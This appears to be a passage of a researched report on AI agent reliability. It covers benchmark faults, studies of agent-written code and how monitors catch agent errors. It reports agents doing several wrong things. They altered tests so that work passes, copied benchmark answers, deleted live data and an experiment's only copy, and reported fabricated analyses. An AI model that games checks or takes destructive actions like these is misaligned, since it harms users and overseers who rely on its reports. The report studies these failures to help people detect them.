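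The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the airline tasks from τ-bench, along with GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling. Consistency was low in all the models, and small models often matched or beat larger ones. Part of the small models' advantage may come from the consistency formula, since it counts a task that an agent fails every time as perfectly consistent.

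Their overall reliability index improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and barely at all on GAIA. The index also covers how well agents cope with disturbances and how accurately they judge their chances of success. Its consistency component lowers an agent's score for reaching the same result by different steps, which might concern an auditor but wouldn't matter to a patient who got the right appointment. The index's slow rise doesn't prove that results for customers have improved as slowly.

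Many models also succeeded less often when instructions were reworded, though the latest ones coped somewhat better. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase each instruction five times without changing its meaning, much as one customer says "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". A company that tests its agent with one phrasing per request would miss this weakness. Most models coped well with injected faults such as failed tool calls.

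Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to check the τ-bench runs for broken rules. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation in all models was a wrong charge or refund. These counts depend on a model's judgment, so they are less certain than results from comparing database entries.

### What these tests miss

Simulated users also make mistakes. Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol assign a cause to each failed run by two models on the Japanese tasks. It attributed 94 of the 174 failures to the agent, 62 to the simulated user and 18 to the test itself. By this count, the agents were at fault in 5.6% of all runs, compared with a raw failure rate of 10.4%. The simulated user follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese than in English, so its errors may cause fewer failures in English tests.

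A simulated user can also be too easy to deal with. The one in Thinkingbox cooperates and never changes its goal, whereas real customers may be uncooperative or change their goals. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are poor proxies for real people in tests of agents.

Answer keys can also be wrong, as in coding tests. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Some of GPT-4o's failures on the airline tasks in 2024 may therefore have been due to errors in the test. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but Yano and colleagues still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on six faulty airline tasks in English, compared with 95.1% on 41 sound ones.

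In some faulty tasks, the customer's instructions don't specify which of several payment cards to use, but the answer key counts only one as correct. With two cards, an agent that picks at random passes half the time, and its pass^8 on that task is 0.4%. Such tasks can make a competent agent look erratic, and they lower pass^k more than they lower the average pass rate.

WorkBench had similar faults. One task told the agent to move a meeting two hours later, so that it would end at 18:30, although the instructions said that no meeting may end after 18:00. The answer key listed the move as the correct action, so a model that rightly refused failed the task. Styles and Miller changed the wording or the answer of 56 tasks, 8% of the total.

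Scoring errors can also inflate an agent's score. The τ-bench software treated an empty reply as a technical fault, tried again up to three times and then left the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half of its airline runs with empty replies but scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted those runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%.

Even a sound test can miss rare errors if it is too small. An agent that makes a mistake at random once in 1,000 tasks has about an even chance of completing 690 tasks without one. A clinic group that handles 10,000 bookings a month would then see about ten errors a month from an agent with a perfect test score. Tests built from templates are more likely to miss such errors, because ten variants of one request cover fewer unusual situations than ten different requests.

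Finally, the live system changes after the test as companies move databases, rename fields and update tools. *Agent-Diff* gives an idea of how much a new interface can matter. In July 2025 Box introduced the Hub API, which lets other software manage its hubs. The training data of most of the tested models ended before then. Giving the agents the relevant documentation raised scores by 19 points on average on hub tasks and by about 3 points on other Box tasks. An agent that passed its tests before such a change may need new documentation to do the same work.

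An agent's performance can also depend on the provider, the company that runs the model. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard uses airline tasks to compare how well different providers serve the same model. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, and a company using an agent could do so whenever it changes the model, the provider, the tools or the written rules. It also has to update the sandbox along with the live system, or the agent will keep passing tests on software the company no longer uses.

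## Studies of flawed code written by agents

Evaluations of office work compare an agent's actions with an answer key. For code, the answer key is usually a set of tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In everyday programming, nobody gives the agent these tests, and it often writes both the code and the tests that are supposed to check it.

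### How wrong code passes for right

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to write monthly billing for a subscription service that opens on 1 April. The agent's function finds the next payment date by adding 30 days to the last one. The agent's test checks that the payment after 1 April falls on 1 May, and it passes because April has 30 days. But the function schedules the following payment for 31 May instead of 1 June. A customer who joins on opening day pays twice in May and thirteen times in her first year.

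| Last payment | Correct next payment | Adding 30 days gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | 1 May | 1 May |
| 1 May 2026 | 1 June | 31 May |
| 10 July 2026 | 10 August | 9 August |
| 31 January 2027 | The request doesn't say | 2 March |

The last row is a gap in the specification, the description of what the code should do. There is no 31 February, so the company could charge this customer on 28 February or on 1 March. It also has to decide whether to return her billing date to the 31st in March. If nobody decides, the agent will pick an answer and may not tell anyone it had a choice.

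An agent that treats a month as 30 days in its code will probably do the same in its tests. If it adds a test that starts on 1 May, it may enter 31 May as the expected date instead of 1 June, and the test will pass because the code contains the same mistake. More tests written this way would add very little. Zhao and colleagues found that unverified assumptions of this kind were the most common cause of failure in the coding runs they read.

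Suppose the agent uses calendar months instead. In Python, requesting the date 31 February raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless the code handles it. The agent can prevent the crash by making the program ignore the exception. The program then keeps running, but the customer who joined on 31 January gets no new payment date, and the company stops charging her without anyone noticing.

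Finally, the agent may change a test. Suppose an employee has already written a test that expects 1 June after 1 May. The 30-day function returns 31 May, so it fails. The agent can correct the function or change the expected date to 31 May, and either way the final report will show that every test passed. Tests have to change when requirements do, so a ban on changing them would be too strict, but a reviewer needs to see that a test was changed.

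Two studies suggest how unreliable the tests can be. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions when Claude generated code for a program written entirely by AI. On 15 of them, a test failed and the agent then corrected an error before committing its work. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the code, and in the other three the agent had not updated a test after a correct change. The researchers found these errors by looking for a failed test followed by a successful one, so they could not have found a mistake that the code and its test shared.

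*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at fixes that agents wrote to make software run more efficiently. The agents changed tests in more than a third of these fixes, but only one fix in nine included a performance test. In most of the accepted fixes, the tests also passed on the old code. The study suggests that a performance test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. The same standard works for the billing function, where a test from 1 April passes before and after the repair, but a test from 1 May fails before it and passes after it.

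### Benchmarks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the best-known coding benchmarks, take tasks from the history of real software projects. The agent writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and a program grades it with the project's own tests, which the agent has not seen. Because the agent didn't write these tests, they don't share its assumptions, but they have other faults.

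In February, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly because of contamination, meaning that material from the benchmark's tasks had reached the models in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

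The audit covered the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly faulty. Agents then investigated each flagged task, with access to its code and tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1% of the 731).

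OpenAI describes four kinds of fault:

- The tests demand a particular way of writing the code that the instructions never mention.
- The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce.
- The instructions point to the wrong behaviour.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

The first three faults make good code fail, while the fourth lets bad code pass. The engineers chose the fourth as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. So even tests that professional developers wrote for their own projects can miss part of what the code was supposed to do.

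A single model passed 80.3% of the tasks, and about 30% of the tasks were broken, so the broken tasks it passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

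The 30% is an estimate by OpenAI, whose own models the benchmark ranks, and neither group of reviewers looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable, sometimes because the tests require the exact name that the original programmer gave to a part of the code. That range counts only tasks whose tests reject good solutions, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's higher figure.

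### Patches that passed the tests but not the maintainers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* in 2026. For the study, four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 tasks in three projects.

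The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the AI results to this baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the agents' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

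The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because it was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons fit this report's definition of an erroneous action. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more test-passing patches with core faults than its predecessor, while many of Claude Opus 4's rejected patches had only quality problems.

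A model can appear much more capable when tests judge its code than when maintainers do. Judged by tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes, but judged by maintainers, it did so only on tasks of about 8 minutes. METR considers this gap its firmest result here. It is less sure that agents improved more slowly under human review, a finding that weakened when only the leading model of each period was counted.

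The agents had a single attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments, which put them at a disadvantage. However, METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. All five models are at least a year old. The coding-agent company Cognition has since built a benchmark with more than 20 maintainers, who define what they would accept in their own projects. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggled with it, but the company has an interest in how people judge coding agents.

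### Agent-written and human-written code compared

METR didn't test whether AI or human code contains more defects, since the two sets of patches were produced under different conditions. Other researchers have compared AI and human code on a much larger scale, mostly with static analysis, which uses software to look for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared over 500,000 Python and Java code samples written by human developers and by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI code contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) gave models the same descriptions and inputs as human-written functions, which produced almost 800,000 pairs of human and AI functions. In Python and Java, the models wrote more functions with vulnerabilities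 than people did. In C, the human code had more of the most serious findings because it contained more patterns that can corrupt memory.

Both studies tested models that wrote isolated pieces of code. An agent can read the rest of the project, run the tests and try again, so its error rates may be quite different. The AI functions in the second study were about half as long as the human ones and had about half as many branches (points where the code chooses between cases). Short code is easier to read, but it may be short because it leaves out an unusual case such as 31 January.

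*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result for finished work in a large company. The study followed 3.52 million code changes over the year to April 2026. The researchers work at Google but describe the company only as one whose products billions of people use. The company's tools recorded which characters came from AI as developers wrote the code, so the researchers did not have to guess. The AI share of code across major languages rose from 29% to 69% during the year.

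In C++, AI code had 23% more warnings about wasted computing resources per line than human code, but 6% fewer about correctness and safety. These counts come from the final versions, after reviewers and automated checks had removed some of the problems. Earlier, AI changes failed to build on the company's systems about 1.3 times as often as human changes, and reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved. The figure for objections does not adjust for size, and the typical AI change had 89 lines compared with 33 for a human one.

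The study counts autocompleted lines and work by autonomous agents together, so it can't show which caused more problems. A static analyser would probably not flag the billing function, because adding 30 days to a date is valid code and nothing in it shows that the company meant a calendar month. The 6% advantage in correctness warnings is therefore weak evidence about errors of this kind.

### What happens after code is accepted

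On the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer or agent proposes a change in a pull request, and someone with authority over the project merges it into the main version. The site keeps a public history, so researchers can follow what happens to the change afterward.

The merge rate is a poor measure of errors. A maintainer may reject correct code because another change already solved the problem or nobody had time to look at it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis in which abandoned reviews, duplicates and failed builds or tests accounted for most of the rejected agent pull requests. In another study, Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections.

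Later fixes are better evidence. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) collected 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Devin and GitHub Copilot, and 5,044 by people in the same group of popular projects. They searched for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, changed at least one of the same files and were merged within 30 days. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each one repaired the earlier change. A person checked a sample of 60 fixes that the model had confirmed and agreed with the model on 54.

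Over the same period, 3.68% of the agents' merged changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of the human ones, a difference of about one additional fix for every 75 changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Agents and people may have had different kinds of tasks and different work habits within a project, which could explain part of the gap. Agents wrote 70% of the fixes to their own changes, and an agent that quickly opens a second pull request leaves a visible fix where a careful programmer might have corrected the first before merging it. Within a project, changes that took many rounds of work before merging were much more likely to need a fix.

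All these pull requests date from before August 2025, and the 30-day limit excludes defects that take longer to appear. If the company in the example merges its billing function on 1 April, every customer who joins that month has a correct second payment date. The first wrong charge comes on 31 May, 60 days after the merge, even if the company first releases the function to a few customers. The study would not count a fix made in June.

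Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran static analysis before and after 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects and tracked each problem the changes introduced. Of these problems, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the projects. Many such problems are minor, and a project may reasonably leave them alone, so the figure doesn't measure the share of serious defects that developers missed.

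### Does a flat revert rate show flat quality?

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. Companies like to count reverts because they are easy to find in the records and seem to show how often new code went wrong.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mainly used Cursor and then Claude Code, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's labels.

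| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. The merge rate drifted down by six points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but write that they can't rule out some loss of quality, because many defects and incidents don't lead to a revert.

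Their caution is justified, because developers revert a defective change only if they notice the defect, trace it to that change, and prefer removing the change to repairing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of changes contain a serious defect and developers notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share of defective changes doubles to 8% but developers notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%.

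The company's review figures make it plausible that reviewers were noticing a smaller share of bugs. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier volume and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. Reviews do find bugs before merging. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), developers revised 45% of 475 agent pull requests before merging them, and 48% of the revised ones needed a bug fix.

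Reviewers may also miss bugs that cause harm later, without anyone tracing the harm to a change. When someone does find a bug, an agent can write a repair within minutes, so reverting the change is no longer the quickest fix. In the billing example, other parts of the software may depend on the new function by June, so an engineer who learns of the double charge would correct the date calculation and leave the rest in place. The revert count would be zero even though the company had overcharged customers.

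In the study, pull requests that fixed bugs grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The fixes may have repaired old defects or new ones from AI code, and the researchers had no records to distinguish the two. They also report that pull requests labeled as AI were less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that remove earlier code. This finding concerns who wrote the reverts, so it doesn't show whether developers later removed AI-written changes more or less often than human ones.

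Two findings, however, make a large rise in obvious breakages unlikely. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. Tran and colleagues found that, at a company with extensive automated checks, AI code was reverted about 0.9 times as often as human code. Neither finding rules out a rise in errors that take longer to surface.

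Not all projects review AI code less carefully than other code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a much smaller gap, with AI changes typically reviewed at a rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that some very active users accounted for it. Human reviewers did, however, write fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those made without AI. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from humans.

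To find out whether code quality has changed, a company could randomly sample merged changes from before and after it adopted agents, and have engineers test them equally thoroughly without knowing who wrote them. This would take more work than counting reverts, but the result wouldn't depend on which defects people happened to notice.

### Production failures

Records of failures in live software would be the most direct evidence of harm, but a limited search of research papers found no study comparing how often agent-written and human-written code causes such failures. The best-known incidents don't provide this comparison. In the PocketOS, Replit and Kiro cases, the agents caused damage by deleting live data or systems, rather than through flaws in code they had written earlier. The faulty login check from Lovable is more relevant, but a single case can't show how often such failures happen.

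To calculate a rate, a company would have to link each failure to the change that caused it, and then to whoever wrote that change. The records Tran and colleagues used could supply the second link, since they show which parts of a change came from AI. The researchers also found that, in live software, computing use grew about 5% more over the year, and memory use about 8% more, in functions written mostly by AI than in those written mostly by humans. The extra use costs the company money, but it doesn't measure how many errors reached customers.

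### What finds such defects

A test is most useful if its author works from the requirement and has not seen the code. Someone who interprets "monthly" by the calendar might well try 1 May or the end of January, and either date would expose the fault. A second agent can write such tests if it receives the original request rather than the first agent's summary. If the request is vague, both agents can still make the same assumption.

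Independent tests also miss some flaws. *SecProbe* (2026) had agents repair security flaws and graded their patches with tests that try to exploit the flaw. Experts judged eight of 100 passing patches incomplete because they blocked the particular inputs used in the tests without enforcing the underlying rule.

In a property-based test, the developer states a rule that must hold for every input, and a program generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For the billing function, the rule could be that the next payment falls on the same day of the following month, or on the last day of that month if it is too short. Adding 30 days breaks this rule for 240 of the 365 possible starting dates in 2026, so a test of ten random dates would miss the fault only about once in 45,000 attempts.

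A weaker rule, requiring only that the next payment fall in the following month, would catch the fault much less often. The function breaks that rule on just nine starting dates: the first day of each 31-day month, and 30 and 31 January. A test of ten random dates would miss the fault 78% of the time, and a test of a hundred would miss it 8% of the time. The developer also can't write the stronger rule until the company decides what happens to the customer who joined on 31 January.

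Mutation testing checks the tests instead of the code. A tool inserts deliberate faults, called mutants, and counts how many make a test fail. If it changes 30 days to 29 or 31 in the billing function, the test from 1 April fails both times, so the test suite gets a perfect score even though the original function is wrong. Mutation testing would be more informative after the repair. If the tool then replaced the correct calendar month with 30 days, the April test would still pass, and the developer would learn that this test can't detect the original error.

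None of these studies measured how many defects property-based or mutation tests find in agent-written code. The figures for the billing function follow from the calendar and apply only to this example.

Static analysis would probably miss the 30-day error but could warn about the ignored exception, because tools can recognise code that catches an error and does nothing with it. Its warnings can also help an agent write better code. Tran and colleagues had an agent rewrite 50 functions and, in some runs, told it which kinds of inefficiency to avoid. The functions from those runs had 11.1% fewer of the targeted warnings than those from an ordinary prompt. The gain is modest and concerns wasted resources rather than wrong results.

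The last method is to have a second model review the change. The company in the study by He and colleagues came to rely on AI review for most of its code, but the study doesn't report how many defects the reviewers caught. In *SecProbe*, two model judges rated 353 patches from 0 to 100. Their ratings differed by more than 20 points for 41 patches, and an expert who decided these cases found 29 of the patches incomplete. Disagreement between two reviewers may be a good reason to call in a person, but it can't reveal patches that both judged wrongly. The *SecProbe* judges also had a known good solution to compare each patch with, which a company usually doesn't have.

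Reviewers also vary widely in quality. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a system that improves coding agents and their reviewers together, tested several model reviewers on patches with known test results. Only the reviewer with the best score on a separate check could tell the failing patches from the passing ones. One set of instructions had told the reviewer to prefer a pass if the evidence was balanced. That would favor the billing function, which is short and tidy and comes with a passing test. Before relying on a model reviewer, a company can test it by mixing functions like this one into ordinary changes and counting how many the reviewer stops.

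## How errors are found in running systems

Even a well-tested agent will make some errors once it starts work. Real requests don't come with correct answers to check against, so people or software have to notice the errors in other ways.

### Five ways an error comes to light

Suppose the clinic's agent has booked the patient for Friday 23 October when she meant the 30th, and has told her only that she is "all set for next Friday".

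The patient may be the first to notice the error. If the clinic texts her on Thursday that her appointment is the next day, she can call the same day. If it sends no reminders, she may find out at the reception desk on the 30th, nine days after the booking.

An error may also cause a later step to fail. At 9:00 on the 23rd a patient doesn't come, and a receptionist marks the appointment as missed. Nothing in that entry shows that the agent was involved, so the clinic may blame the patient.

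A program can find some errors by comparing records. If an agent writes 30 October in a note for a doctor but 23 October in the calendar, the program can find the mismatch within minutes.

The clinic can also have someone read a random sample of conversations, but if they read one in a hundred, there is only a 1% chance that the sample includes this booking. Finally, the clinic can use a monitor, which is software that reads an agent's actions and flags suspected errors. It may raise an alert as soon as the agent makes the booking.

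### Who notices, and how late

A limited search found no study that counts these routes across deployed agents. The nearest large dataset covers the cloud services that supply the models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and monitors reported the rest. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in other cloud services.

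Part of the difference may disappear as the services mature, since almost half of them were still in development or preview. Most of the severe incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments, which software can measure. In 14.5% of them, the service returned a bad result without an error, and users often reported these cases. A wrong booking resembles these cases. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves models, explains that ordinary alarms miss such failures because the service returns a success code and passes every standard health check.

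In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed one AI personal assistant for eight weeks. The assistant, built on OpenClaw, runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and alerts. In 22 incidents, something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. A person reading the output noticed roughly 70% of these failures, for instance because a digest looked shallow or a report never arrived. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu estimates that noticing a silent failure takes ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

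In one of these incidents, a logging fault put error messages where a job expected notes to summarise. The model turned the error messages into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the system sent it out as a routine digest.

The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of these failures, but Wu included only failures that automated checks had missed, so this doesn't show that the tests were useless. Wu also built the system, ran it and classified the incidents with help from Claude, so the 70% is a rough figure from a single case.

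Public incidents give a similar impression. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) found that 53% of 36 incidents had triggered no alert and were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This is also one researcher's classification, and it defines AI broadly. Bajaj counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI failure, although it contained no language model.

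Users don't complain about many errors. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. When answers from three newer models replaced the originals, there were fewer failures, but most of these failures still drew no reaction. The share that goes unreported may be lower for agents, because a passenger who loses a flight through an agent's error has more reason to complain than someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot.

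### How teams check their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Among 31 respondents with deployed systems, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used models to judge it and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and the figures include checks made during development.

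All the interviewed teams that used a model judge combined it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts examine the low-scoring ones. The teams also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones, and only this check can find errors in responses the judge scored highly.

Some teams learn of errors late no matter how they organise their checks. One team using an AI agent for insurance work learned of the agent's errors through financial losses and delays in approving patients' treatment.

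Companies record what agents do more often than they check whether it was right. LangChain's survey *State of Agent Engineering* found that 94% of respondents with agents in production had some way of observing them, and 71.5% could trace a run in full. Only 37.3% of organisations evaluated live runs. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* reports that fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their tools for observing and restricting agents. Both companies sell software for building or checking agents, so they have a commercial interest in such findings.

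### What to log

A reviewer needs to know what information the agent had when it acted. For their collection of failed runs, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, kept all messages, tool calls and tool outputs, along with whatever they could observe of the system the agent was working on. For the clinic's booking, a useful log would contain:

- the patient's exact words;
- the date, time and time zone that the model received;
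- the booking call with its arguments, and the booking software's full reply;
- the calendar entry before and after the call;
- the agent's closing message;
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools.

The booking for 23 October would look normal to a reviewer who couldn't see the patient's words. The reviewer would also need the date the model received to tell whether the agent had misread "next Friday" or started from the wrong day.

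Logs can also be misleading. In one of Wu's incidents, a digest failed two days in a row with the message "502: Bad Gateway". The cause, an exhausted quota at a model provider, was given in the provider's response, but each program that passed the error on dropped part of the explanation.

In the 60-day incident, a backup failed because the operating system had denied it access to a disk. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic programs, so they returned nothing, and the log recorded the empty results as normal. A log therefore has to show whether a program found nothing or was unable to check.

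Detailed logs create a privacy risk. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, and a full log of their work will contain that data too.

### Four kinds of monitor

**Fixed rules** check each tool call against conditions written in advance, such as a ban on booking past dates or deleting live data. They are fast, and their alerts are easy to explain. However, if a patient writes "next" to mean the following week and the agent books 23 October, in the current week, the booking breaks no ordinary rule. The clinic could flag every current-week booking when the patient wrote "next", which would catch this error but also flag patients who did mean the 23rd.

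Format checks catch very few errors. An invalid tool call was the critical failure in only one of the 170 failed runs that Barke and colleagues annotated.

Rules are better at catching known kinds of error than new ones. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) tried to automate the way a user reads an assistant's output and notices errors. Five rules drawn from past incidents pass suspicious texts to a model judge, which must quote its evidence word for word. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left no trace in the texts that such a program could find. The rules caught all six test cases with known patterns and none of the four with new ones. The program itself failed silently ten times during development. It then ran for 12 days with its alerts on and raised none, so its accuracy in live use is unknown.

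In **reconciliation**, a program extracts a claim from the agent's message, such as a date or a refund, and checks it against the system of record without going through the agent. If Delta had checked the claim that McCarthy's return flight "remains booked" against its ticketing system, it would have found the error at once.

A check that an agent's action succeeded may need repeating. For example, if a clinic's booking function holds a slot for only fifteen minutes, a check after one minute will pass even though the hold later lapses.

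Reconciliation resembles the state checks in benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues at Villanova point out that benchmark software has access that a deployed system may lack. Benchmarks also specify the correct result in advance. In a live system, reconciliation can only check whether the agent's message matches the calendar, so it misses the error if the agent books the wrong date, such as 23 October, and reports that same date.

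**Statistical alarms** go off when an event's rate is unusual. Chen and colleagues describe a monitor that reports an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. A lower threshold would make it more sensitive but could cause more false alarms.

A clinic group whose AI agent handles bookings could look for errors by tracking missed appointments. In an invented example, the agent makes 10,000 bookings a month and patients normally miss 500 of them. Chance alone moves that total by about 22 (one standard deviation). If the agent gets one date in 1,000 wrong, it causes at most ten more missed appointments, too few to notice in the total. If it gets one in 100 wrong, the total could rise by nearly 100, which would stand out but wouldn't show which bookings were wrong.

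**Model judges** read some or all of the trajectory and assess whether the agent acted correctly. If a patient asks an agent to book an appointment for "next Friday", a judge can compare the booking with the request, but it may interpret the date the same way the agent did. The judge is more likely to help if it is told to check whether the request had another reasonable reading and whether the agent checked which one the patient meant.

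Wang and colleagues at Villanova argue that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use. Agents often ignore contrary evidence in their own logs, so even a judge that reads only those logs may find evidence the agent ignored. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) shows that several monitors can be wrong about the same action, so adding more doesn't always help.

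| Monitor | Agent says 30 October but books the 23rd | Agent says and books the 23rd, but the patient meant the 30th |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No, since both dates are valid | Only with a special rule for phrases such as "next Friday" |
| Reconciliation | Yes | No |
| Statistical alarm | Only if it happens often | Only if it happens often |
| Model judge | Probably, if it sees the tool call | Sometimes, if it recognises the ambiguity |

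### Finding the step that failed

Once a company knows that a run went wrong, it has to find out where. People needed 20 to 24 minutes per run to do this for the AgentRx collection, or 62.5 hours for all 170 runs. The AgentRx software automates the search in four stages:

1. It converts the log into a standard format.
2. It writes conditions that the run should satisfy, based on the tool descriptions, any company policy and the earlier steps.
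3. It checks each step against these conditions, using ordinary code for some and a language model for others.
4. It gives the violations and the evidence for them to a model judge, which picks the first failure from which the agent did not recover.

In one example, a shopping agent reports 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx counts the options in the tool's response and finds that the reported number is wrong.

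Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx is 75% better on average than earlier methods at locating the critical step. This is a relative gain, so a method that found the right step in 14% of runs, about as often as the best early method on Who&When, would improve to roughly 25%.

*Diagnosing with Insights* describes AgentScope, a tool that turns a run's log into a graph of linked steps and checks it for ten types of failure. At its best, AgentScope found the failed step in 77.8% of the runs by automatically generated agent teams in the Who&When benchmark, but in only 34.5% of those by hand-built systems. On a new set of successful runs into which the researchers had inserted failures, its best result was 54.1%. GPT-5.1, the best model judge without this structure, reached only 18.15% accuracy at attributing failures.

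All these methods start from runs already known to have failed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also covers successful runs. People marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and science. In 38.5% of those runs, the agent never noticed that mistake.

Some runs passed their final test after doing serious damage. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A monitor that checked only the final result would have missed the deletion.

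Six leading models then tried to find the first mistake in each run. The best score was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Scout, a much smaller model trained on the human labels, did better. The researchers also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at a task, which raised success on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among attempts helps only where a failed attempt has no real effects, so it would not suit bookings.

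Model judges are better alarms than one would expect from these low scores. An alarm only has to show that a run needs attention, and the six models were better at telling whether a run had failed than at finding the first mistake. They still made systematic errors, with some flagging too many correct runs and others missing real failures.

### Correcting an agent during a run

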